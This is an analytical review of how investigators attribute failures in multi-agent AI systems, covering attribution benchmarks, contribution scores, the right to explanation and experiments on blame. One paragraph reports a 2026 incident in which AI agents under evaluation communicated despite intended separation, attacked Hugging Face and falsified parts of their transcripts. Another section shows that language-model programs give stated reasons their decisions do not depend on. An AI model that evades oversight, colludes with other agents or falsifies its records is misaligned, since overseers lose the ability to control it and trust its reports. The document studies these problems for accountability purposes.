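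$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1,\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\,\}$$

In the example, this is the Database agent at step 2.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, because the adjustment also removes every later mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. This avoids the problem but requires finding out or guessing how the other agents would have reacted.

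In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the responsible step differently, as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an error, they blame the missed check. In the example, this puts the blame on the Analyst at step 3.

Their rule resembles Niu and colleagues' focus on the last chance to avoid a crash, but it also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Without that addition, the rule would tend to blame agents that acted near the end of the log. The Planner could still have rerun the query at step 4, so the failure wasn't inevitable even after the Analyst's mistake. The Analyst is responsible because checking was its job, so the judgement is based on duty as well as cause.

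A Shapley calculation would assign half the responsibility to the Database agent and half to the Analyst, since either could have prevented the wrong answer. All three results are consistent with the same facts. An investigator therefore has to choose a definition of responsibility before asking how accurately a method finds the responsible agent.

### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that CaptainAgent assembled and 58 from Magentic-One. The systems were trying to answer practical questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

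The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were correct when it was not given the solution to the team's task.

| Method | Agent, automatically built teams | Step, automatically built teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
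|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

The method that read the whole log found the right agent about half the time. But for the automatically built teams, all three methods were worse than random choice at finding the right step. Telling GPT-4o the right answer to the task helped the step-by-step method most, raising its step accuracy on those teams to 25.5 per cent. In the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 steps or more, step accuracy fell to almost zero under every method. Two models designed for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not do consistently better.

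Step accuracy is usually lower than agent accuracy, partly because of how the two are measured. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. A method that finds the right step also identifies the right agent.

Finding the step is also harder than finding the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires a broad view of every agent's behaviour, whereas finding a step requires picking out one detail in a long text, which language models often do poorly. That would explain why reading the whole log worked best on average for finding agents and worst for finding steps. But a developer may not need the exact step. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one 43 per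 cent of the time.

The figures for agents can also overstate how well the methods work. In the Magentic-One logs, the web-browsing agent caused failures most often, and all three methods correctly identified this pattern across the whole set. That result can help a developer decide which agent to improve first. It is less useful for explaining a particular failure, because a method could score well by naming the web-browsing agent in every uncertain case. A better test would compare each method with a rule that always names the most frequently responsible agent, since random choice is too easy to beat.

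### Better records and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues suspected that poor logs were part of the difficulty. They judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases from the agents' outputs alone. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, which also records each agent's instructions, the messages it received and the results from its tools. Its 220 failed runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but the researchers treat its planning and tool-use components as separate parties.

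They mainly used a program that could search the record and look up details before naming a culprit. When it knew the right answer to the original task, it gave these results:

| Evidence | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Complete records | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Complete records and repeated runs | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Complete records helped far more than repeated runs. In the order-value example, they would show that the Analyst had been instructed to check the dates. Without seeing that instruction, nobody could tell that it had neglected its job. In a comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, while two smaller models did worse.

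Even with complete records, the program had trouble finding early mistakes in Magentic-One. It identified the decisive step in 8 per cent of cases when that step fell in the first third of the run, and in 52 per cent when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until another agent tries to carry it out. An investigator who relies on such a program may therefore stop at the agent that carried out the plan and overlook the one that made it.

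For the repeated runs, the program listed suspicious steps, then restarted the system at those steps and tested what happened under different conditions. This method seems close to a direct test of the definition, but it found the correct step in only about six more of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues mostly replayed single steps and expect more thorough experiments to help.

Chance also makes the responsible agent hard to identify, because language models can give different outputs each time and a team may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. If a team succeeds in four of ten unchanged reruns and in nine of ten after a correction to the Database agent's query, the correction appears to have raised the success rate. A single successful rerun would be very weak evidence of this. FAMAS, a method from 2025, repeats the failed task many times and looks for patterns.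 Liao and colleagues note that such methods need a lot of computing power, and that FAMAS also needs the correct answer to the task.

Yang and colleagues propose calculating Shapley values from repeated runs. They would replay the recorded run until a removed agent's first turn, then put a fixed substitute in that agent's place and let the remaining agents respond afresh. This accounts for how one agent's action changes what the others do, which also mattered in the sepsis simulations.

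They would use this calculation only for successful runs, because a failed run scores zero in their system and leaves no total to divide into percentages. For failed runs, they look for the first error. They warn against treating everything after that error as wrong, because a later agent may be trying to correct it. They have not yet tested the proposal.

### Tracing how an error spread

Liao and colleagues try to separate the source of an error from its later symptoms without rerunning the system. Their method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure became visible and uses a language model to build a graph linking each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. EMFA follows the graph back from the failure. The model then goes through the relevant steps in order and marks where an error entered, where other agents passed it on and where it was corrected.

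In the order-value example, the method traces the final answer back to the Analyst's calculation and then to the half-year figure at step 2. The Database agent introduced the error, and the Analyst and the Planner passed it on. A separate part of the method looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. Together, the two searches produce at most four candidates. The model then assesses whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

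With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answers, EMFA achieved these results on Who&When:

| Logs | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) | Best earlier result for the step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 74.1 | 32.8 | 29.3 |
| Automatically built teams | 66.7 | 50.0 | 45.6 |

These are large improvements over asking GPT-4o to read the log, but the lead over the best earlier method, which also builds a graph, is much smaller. Only 58 of the logs came from Magentic-One, so a difference of 3.5 percentage points there is two logs.

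Without the graph search for spreading errors, step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs dropped to 1.7 per cent. In the last stage, a model predicts what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but nobody corrects the step and reruns the system to check. EMFA also includes rules for close cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may help EMFA match the experts who labelled Who&When without making it accurate on other systems.

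Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, and all of them did worse, possibly because the instructions suit GPT-4o particularly well. Accuracy depends heavily on how a method uses its model, and these results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

The three approaches need different evidence and fail in different ways:

| Approach | What it needs | Main weaknesses |
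|---|---|---|
| A model reads the log | The log | Low accuracy in long logs, and no test of the model's guess |
| The team runs again after a change | The working system, its original settings and a way to recognise success | High cost and varying results, and some real-world actions can't be repeated |
| A model traces how the error spread | A log that shows how agents used one another's information | Mistakes in the graph, missed patterns of failure, and no test of the final judgement |

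An outside investigator may have only the first of these options. If a company keeps only its agents' outputs, nobody can later reconstruct what each agent knew. *DCFA* (2026) likewise gives agents' partial view of events and their dependence on one another as reasons why attribution is harder for a team than for a single agent.

### Is there only one responsible agent?

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if each failure had one correct culprit. But the experts who labelled Who&When marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain, and often found mistakes by several agents in one log. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the published labels don't show the original doubt.

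In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the disagreements. They collected 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent for a benchmark called MP-Bench, and three experienced AI engineers marked every step that they thought had helped to cause the failure. The engineers worked independently and could mark as many steps as they liked. Among the steps that at least one engineer marked, agreement was low:

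| Engineers who marked the step | Share of marked steps (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2 |
| Two | 27.8 |
| One | 56.1 |

Some of the disagreement reflected different ideas about how to do the task. One engineer might expect a team to search the web first and count writing code instead as a mistake, while another might accept either. Expert knowledge of the log cannot settle this, because the log doesn't include a standard for the right strategy.

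However, these numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement about which agent was mainly responsible. A strict engineer may mark six steps and a lenient one only the worst, even if both would blame the same agent most. Two engineers may also mark different steps by the same agent. Chen and colleagues gave their experts a stricter definition and asked for one agent and one step. The experts' first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a common measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A clear definition seems to remove much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

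In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to analyse each log three times, and ranked the steps by how often a model chose them. They then scored this ranking against the engineers' ranking from 0 to 1, giving the most credit for putting widely marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One logs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on logs from automatically built teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31.

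The models found many of the steps that concerned the engineers. This doesn't show that the earlier benchmarks caused the poor results, because scoring a ranking allows partial credit that exact-match scoring doesn't, and the models and logs also differed. A fairer comparison would score the same answers to the same logs both ways. Neither benchmark shows that the marked steps caused the failures, since the labels are expert judgements and the engineers did not rerun the agent teams.

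Still, a ranking would often give a forum better information than a single name. In the order-value example, it could show that all three experts faulted the Database agent and two also faulted the Analyst. The forum would have to remember that two out of three measures agreement among experts, not the Analyst's share of the responsibility.

A method can also allow several culprits from the start. *VerifyMAS* (2026) has a model list every agent for which there is reasonably strong evidence of a contribution. Its rules exclude an agent that only followed another agent's faulty instructions, unless its own action also contributed. Under these rules, both the Database agent and the Analyst would be listed. The Planner delivered the wrong answer to the manager, but it might be left off because it only repeated what the Analyst had told it.

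### Can investigators trust an agent's stated reasons?

Logs often contain agents' explanations of their own decisions. For example, the Analyst might have written that it accepted the figures because both covered a full year. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision, so an investigator who treats the explanation as evidence of what went wrong could be misled.

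*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to test whether a program's decision depends on the reasons it gives. The researchers studied programs that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a program rejected a patient, they edited the medical record so that its stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the program again. For example, if a program rejected someone only because of a low kidney-function result, it should accept them once the record shows a normal result. Another language model checked the edits and discarded those that were unrealistic or created new grounds for rejection.

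The programs often rejected the patient again. Five programs built on GPT-4.1 changed between 26.6 and 65 per cent of their rejections. One of them changed its decision in 48.9 per cent of cases, and a version explicitly told to list the changes needed for eligibility did so in 57.7 per cent. A program built on the newer GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5 per cent.

A clinician judged about 80 per cent of a sample of the edits valid. Even if that rate applied to every program, and every faulty edit had left a rejection in place, the best program would have changed only about 81 per cent of the decisions tested with valid edits, and the worst about 33 per cent.

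An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. A patient may have been ineligible on two grounds when the program mentioned only one. The stated reason would then be real but incomplete, and it wouldn't tell the patient everything that would have to change. The test also covered only rejections.

The researchers' own system, VERDICT, avoids the problem by limiting what the language model does. The model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements. A conventional program then derives the decision and works out which facts would have to change to reverse it. If the translation is correct, changing those facts must reverse the decision. In one set of 363 decisions, translation errors affected 10. Disagreements with the reference answers arose more often from how the system treated missing information than from translation errors.

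This approach suits a decision with written criteria. It would be much harder to apply to an agent searching the web for an answer, because nobody has written down all the rules for a good search. The study also didn't examine teams of agents, so an investigator can't use its percentages to estimate how often the Analyst's explanations would be accurate. But the same kind of test would work on the Analyst. If it says it accepted the figures because they covered full years, an investigator can give it figures that plainly cover six months and see whether it accepts those too.

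Investigators faced these problems on a far larger scale after July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's researchers identified the agent that set up the main message board and another that coordinated much of the work. They could not fully reconstruct every agent's part because some activity was missing from the data, agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, and there was so much material that the researchers had to rely on AI analysis, which was often unreliable. They also could not settle how far OpenAI's conduct contributed, because its earlier training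 incidents, its own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

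## Whether a contribution can justify a decision

Naming the agent that set up the main message board in the Hugging Face attack did not settle who should answer for the attack, and an exact score for that agent's contribution would not have settled it either. Even if the agent contributed 50 per cent of the harm, we would need several further premises to conclude that it should answer for half.

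### From half the cause to half the bill

Suppose a car on a main road hits a van that pulls out of a side road, causing damage of 10,000. The car driver could have prevented the crash by braking, and the van driver could have prevented it by waiting. If the calculation treats both choices as one stage, Niu and colleagues' degree of responsibility is 0.5 for each. An insurer who concludes that the car driver should pay 5,000 needs at least five more premises:

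| Premise | In this crash | Does the score establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The car driver had to take care near the junction | No, because the calculation contains no duties |
| Breach | She took less care than the duty required | No, because it compares her with the safest possible driver, not a reasonably careful one |
| Knowledge | She knew, or should have known, that the van might pull out | No, because it assumes she knew where every vehicle was |
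| Ability to act otherwise | She could have avoided the crash | Partly, because a safer action existed, but in some cases it would have helped only if the van driver had changed course too |
| Sharing rule | Half the causal share means half the cost | No, because such a rule has to come from a law, a contract or a moral argument |

Knowledge and control are harder to establish when one of the agents is a machine that learns. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The makers and users of such a machine may be unable to predict or control what it does, in which case nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. A contribution score can hide this gap because it gives the machine a share and the shares add up to 100 per cent, so responsibility for the whole harm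 appears to have been assigned.

The sharing rule is easy to overlook. Even if both drivers were careless, a forum could divide the cost by causal share, by how careless each driver was, or equally among everyone at fault. If it divides the cost by carelessness and decides that the van driver was four times as careless as the car driver, the car driver would owe 2,000 instead of 5,000. Insurers could also agree to halve all such bills regardless of fault. The car driver's insurer would then pay 5,000, the same figure given by the score, but the agreement would justify the payment and nobody would need to calculate a score.

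### A driver who broke no rule

Suppose instead that the car driver was sober, attentive and below the speed limit, and a parked lorry hid the van until she was too close to stop. She had a duty to take care and she met it. Her score is still 0.5 because she was physically able to brake earlier, but nothing she could see gave her a reason to. Only two of the five premises hold, duty and ability, so the inference fails. If she has to pay, it must be for a reason other than her share of the cause.

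Her score and her fault can vary independently. If the van had been edging out in plain view for three seconds while she read a message on her phone, she would be seriously at fault, but her score would still be 0.5. If she had driven just as carefully as before but the van had been rolling too fast to stop, her score would rise to 1, because only she could have prevented the crash at the decisive moment.

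Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, use two doctors to make a similar point about blame. One orders unnecessary tests to bill for them, and a test happens to reveal a rare tumour, which surgeons remove. The other has strong evidence that a growth is malignant and operates, but it turns out to be benign. The first doctor deserves blame despite contributing to a good outcome, while the second may deserve praise for acting diligently despite causing a needless operation.

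The careful driver's score of 0.5 does support a weaker inference, that she should answer for the outcome in the sense of giving an account of her conduct rather than bearing the consequences. The score is a good reason for an investigator to ask her what she saw and when she braked. Asking doesn't imply that she did wrong, and her answer would supply the facts about what she knew, which the calculation leaves out.

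### Justifying, sanctioning and repairing

Someone could cite a contribution score to justify the original decision, a later sanction or payment, or a choice of which component to repair. The score supports some of these much better than others.

A score calculated after a crash cannot justify the decision that led to it. Suppose the van driver regularly pulls out without being able to see the main road, and causes a crash once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 attempts get no score because there is no crash, but the driver makes the same reckless choice every time. As with the earlier U-turn, a justification would have to be based on what the driver could see and what the rules of the road allowed. A low score would not be enough, since even the car that ran the red light received zero.

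A designer could, however, build a predicted score into the decision, as Mu and Najib propose. The score is then one of the reasons for the action, so a complete explanation has to mention it. The designer must still defend how much weight the score gets. If it gets too little, a delivery robot might accept a higher chance of hitting a cyclist to arrive two minutes earlier.

A forum deciding on a later sanction or payment can use a score as evidence that an agent's conduct made a difference. A fine usually expresses a judgement that someone did wrong, so the forum must also establish a duty, a breach and what the agent knew. A law or contract can provide for compensation without fault. For example, two robotaxi companies might agree to split the repair bills from collisions between their cars according to a particular score, with fixed settings and shared data. The score would then come close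 to justifying a payment by itself, because the companies would already have agreed on everything else.

A legislature could impose a similar rule on everyone, arguing that proving fault is expensive and that charging by causal share gives even drivers with right of way a reason to brake. The careful driver could object that she never agreed to the rule and that it makes her pay for somebody else's mistake. The legislature would have to answer her with an argument about fairness and cost, and her score of 0.5 would not support that argument.

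The score gives the most support to decisions about repairs, because an engineer looking for a missed chance to brake does not need to decide whether anyone was at fault. The engineer still has to find out which component failed, how often the situation arises, what each remedy costs and whether it creates new dangers. A car that brakes for every waiting van, for example, may cause rear-end collisions. The calculation may also miss the cheapest remedy. A mirror at the junction might prevent more crashes than new software, but it receives no score because it isn't an agent.

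Knowing which part to repair doesn't always tell an engineer how to repair it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. The cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. With subtler mistakes, engineers often don't know why a neural network went wrong and have few ways to correct it apart from retraining. They can at least run the repaired system through the same scene to see whether it still makes the mistake, whereas no comparable test can confirm that a driver deserved a fine.

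### The case for a right to explanation

People who face a sanction or a bill may be entitled to an explanation as well as a correct result. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that powerful institutions owe explanations to those subject to their decisions. One of her examples is the school system in Washington, D.C., which used a complex proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

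Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The right to explanation protects an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. They need this most in institutions that they cannot realistically avoid and where others have authority over them.

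Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs after employers gave him personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination against people with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know how to interpret a red score. They need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

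Cost is a more serious difficulty. A full explanation of a complex system would baffle most people, a simple one might mislead them, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules and for experts who can help people use it free of charge. She points to an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing how the program processed their own files.

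Vredenburgh distinguishes causal explanations, which help people plan, from normative explanations, which help them hold a decision-maker to account. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons why applying it was appropriate. A contribution score explains an event causally, so it provides only part of what accountability requires. An insurer that bills the careful driver for 5,000 would also owe her the rule that a driver who contributed half the cause pays half the bill, and the reasons for adopting that rule. She could then object that she had right of way. Given only the score, she might spend months disputing the arithmetic and never raise that objection, which is her strongest.

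The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a research group's notice of their article. The crash example gives their view some support. The two robotaxi companies chose their formula and can hire their own experts, so they have little need for a right that Vredenburgh designed for people with less power.

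### Real reasons and acceptable reasons

Vredenburgh assumes that existing techniques can describe complex models cheaply and accurately enough. Babic and Cohen deny this for post-hoc explanations, in which a simpler model approximates the original after it has made its decision. They count LIME and SHAP among these.

In their analogy, a prisoner asks why a judge refused him parole. The judge's clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacks one. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether it influenced the judge. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions equally well. A prisoner who spends a year earning the diploma may find that it makes no difference.

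The analogy is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP. The clerk only looks at past decisions, whereas both methods run altered records through the model and measure how its output changes. A clerk who could resubmit the prisoner's file with a diploma added would learn much more. Babic and Cohen argue more convincingly that different methods and settings can give different reasons for the same refusal.

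Babic and Cohen also consider an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people mainly want a decision to be justifiable under the community's rules. A bank could then cite any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know why its model made the decision. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a racist judge who cites a lack of remorse when he sentences Black defendants harshly, but never holds it against white defendants. The pattern is discriminatory even though each sentence has an acceptable stated reason. Courts have to tolerate some of this from judges because people often can't identify their own motives, but a company can choose a simple model whose rules anyone can read. Babic and Cohen would make that the default unless there is evidence that an opaque model suits the task better.

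Babic and Cohen's objection about blame follows from this. To blame someone, we usually need to know why they acted as they did, and a post-hoc explanation may give a reason that played no part in the decision. They leave the full argument to future work, and they accept the controversial view that people can appropriately resent an algorithm. The argument doesn't depend on that view, because people who want to blame the bank also need to know its real reasons.

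Contribution scores are less open to the charge of insincerity, since a score of 0.5 doesn't explain why the driver failed to brake. For the same reason, it can't justify blaming her. The score would be the same whether she was reading a message or looking at a child about to run into the road.

People can still use a contribution score insincerely. Suppose an insurer wants to charge young drivers more. After each crash, it tries several baselines and sharing rules and reports whichever result gives the young driver the largest share. Every number it reports is correctly calculated, but none is the reason for the charge. A forum can make this harder by setting the baseline and sharing rule before anyone knows whom they will favour.

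### Judging systems by their outcomes

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for reasons when a machine makes the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, distinguishes what made a difference to a decision from a reason for it. A bank may tell an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. She may still want to know whether loan history matters because it indicates responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be harder to defend. Taylor doubts that an automated system has such reasons to give, and compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

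Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She admits it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and individual autonomy. An applicant who learns that a bank's lending is fair overall still doesn't know what she could do to get a loan.

Buijsman describes a related group of arguments, which hold that a procedure is justified if it gives the right result often enough. The philosopher Alex London, for example, observes that doctors have long used effective treatments without understanding why they work, and that patients suffer if a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

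This is a powerful argument about which systems to allow on the roads. If an automated fleet had half as many serious crashes as human drivers on the same roads, that would be a strong reason to permit it, even if nobody could explain each manoeuvre. But the crash rate wouldn't determine who should pay when one of its cars hits somebody, and the victim may still have a claim against the fleet's operator.

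Buijsman replies that accurate systems do not always produce good outcomes when people work with them. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They got 55.5 per cent right without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 recruiters who used an AI system to help assess job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

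These results show that an accurate system is not enough, but not that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions, and argues that they don't give real understanding. He finds more promise in explanations that make a particular answer easier to check. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

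His practical advice is to avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision a person has to make, such as a contribution score used for insurance claims. A busy claims handler who sees "0.5" on the screen has little to do except approve half the bill. The software could instead show that either driver could have prevented the crash, and that the car driver could not see the van until it was too late. The handler would then have to decide whether anyone had breached a duty, and could explain the decision without citing a score.

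### Who counts as an agent

Explanations can also direct blame towards the wrong party. Lima and colleagues argue that this may happen in two ways. First, a system that gives reasons for its decisions can seem more like a person who acts on reasons, so people may blame the machine and forget its developers. They cite research on bail decisions in which people blamed AI decision-makers about as much as they blamed human judges.

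Second, an explanation can make the person affected seem in control of the outcome. An applicant who learns that more collateral would have got her the loan may appear responsible for not having it, even if she could never have obtained it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk makes a similar objection to explanations of what people should change. She imagines a child-protection system that advises parents to stop drinking or move house if they want to keep their child. The advice may help them, but it implies that the parents are the problem and doesn't address whether the system uses a fair standard.

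Developers can exploit both effects because they choose which explanations people see. Lima and colleagues base their argument on other researchers' findings about blame rather than on direct tests of explanations, and they do not claim that developers are always solely responsible. But developers do have the incentive they describe, because a company saves money if a court or the public blames somebody else.

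Contribution scores could reduce the risk because they require an explicit list of agents, so a reader can see whether the developer is on it. But if the list contains only the parties at the scene, the problem remains and the scores make the result look more precise.

Suppose an automated shuttle hits a cyclist who crosses its path at night. The shuttle's supervisor could have prevented the collision by taking over, and the cyclist could have prevented it by waiting. The company could also have prevented it by giving the shuttle reliable emergency braking. If the calculation treats all these choices as one stage, the Shapley shares depend on how the investigator lists the company:

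| Agents in the calculation | Supervisor | Cyclist | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and cyclist only | 50% | 50% | Not listed |
| Company added as one agent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Company added as three departments that all had to act | 45% | 45% | 10% in total |

In the first row, the supervisor and the cyclist share all the responsibility. Adding the company reduces their shares, but by much less if the investigator lists its software, testing and safety departments separately and each had to do its part to provide the braking. A department then makes a difference only if it joins after the other two and before both the supervisor and the cyclist. This happens in 4 of the 120 possible orders, so each department receives about 3 per cent. The company's conduct is the same in the last two rows, but describing itself as three departments cuts its total share by more than two-thirds.

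The company's share can fall to zero if it made its decision early enough. Niu and colleagues assume safe conduct after a decision. If the company decided against better braking a year before the crash, that decision would therefore receive zero, because the supervisor and the cyclist could still have prevented the collision. To assess the decision, an investigator has to assume more realistic later behaviour, including supervisors who sometimes lose concentration at night.

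Listing the shuttle as an agent creates another problem, because it may receive a large share but can't pay compensation or answer a forum's questions. Somebody has to assign its share to the developer, the operator or the owner, and the calculation doesn't determine which. Lima and colleagues favour holding developers to account, partly because they often have the most money to compensate victims and would otherwise have less reason to make their systems safe. These are policy arguments that don't depend on the size of the shuttle's share.

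An investigator could find the missing agents by using a framework that Lima and colleagues adopt from Cobbe and others. It calls for records of who commissioned a system and why, who built and tested it, how the operator used it and what later investigations found. The records would show, for example, who decided that one person should supervise a shuttle through a ten-hour night shift.

Pamuk would go further and require those in charge to justify the whole system by standards the public has set through politics. For the shuttles, that means looking at more than one crash. If twenty supervisors each received 45 per cent for similar night-time collisions, looking at the scores one at a time would make it seem that twenty employees had been careless. But so many similar collisions would be a strong reason to question the company about its braking system and shifts.

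## What experiments show about explanations, blame and oversight

People's reactions to explanations partly determine whether those twenty night-time collisions make the supervisors or their employer look careless. Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations could direct blame towards the wrong party. Researchers have since tested related predictions with more than 4,000 participants.

An explanation may help people understand a decision, notice that it is wrong, or see it as fair, and it may change whom they blame. An explanation that has one of these effects may not have the others. For example, a hospital could convince a patient that a mistaken diagnosis was fair, or explain the mistake clearly without changing whom the patient blames.

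### Explanations and the allocation of blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system turned down Taylor, a junior software developer. The system gave either no reason, her lack of experience as the reason, or the fact that she was a woman as the reason. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

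The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, used a story set in a hospital. An AI system decided that Taylor, who had the symptoms of a heart attack, was not an urgent case. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, a medical reason or a discriminatory one, and after eight hours of waiting Taylor either received medication or died. The larger experiment added a version about kidney failure and a version in which the system cited race, which doctors sometimes use in decisions about kidney disease.

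When the researchers pooled the three experiments, people who had read a plain reason blamed the system, the developer and the organisation about as much as people who had read no reason. A discriminatory reason increased blame, but mainly for the humans. The table shows the share of the variation in blame that each factor accounts for, leaving the other factors aside. Psychologists usually call a share of 0.01 small and 0.06 medium.

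| Experiment | What varied | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The reason | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Hospital, 406 people | The reason | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Hospital, 406 people | Whether the patient died | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hospital, 538 people | The reason | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Hospital, 538 people | Whether the patient died | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

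Participants seem to have blamed the developer mostly for unfairness and the hospital mostly for harm. Lima and colleagues suggest that blame depended on what each party controlled, since a developer decides how a system reaches its decisions and a hospital decides how to use it.

The reason given for a decision had its largest effect on perceived fairness. In the hiring experiment, it accounted for 33% of the variation, because people thought the decision much less fair when the stated reason was Taylor's gender. In the larger hospital experiment, people judged the racial reason about as unfair as the reasons based on gender, although only the racial reason could be lawful. The researchers confirmed that people noticed when a system gave an explanation, but didn't test whether anyone understood how the system worked.

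These results give developers of discriminatory systems an incentive to have them cite a plain reason such as "experience". Such a reason attracts no more blame than giving no explanation, while a truthful explanation would attract much more. Lima and colleagues raise this possibility, and Slack and colleagues had already shown how a company could build such a system.

In one of the two experiments in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues found that explanations slightly reduced blame for an AI. They had 410 people use an app to help decide which of 15 photographed mushrooms were edible. For about half the participants, the app also highlighted the parts of each photograph that had most influenced its answer and showed example images. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that made the friend ill.

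On a scale from 1 to 7, people who were given no explanations rated the AI's blame at 4.15 on average, and people who were given explanations rated it at 3.72. The difference is small, a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25).

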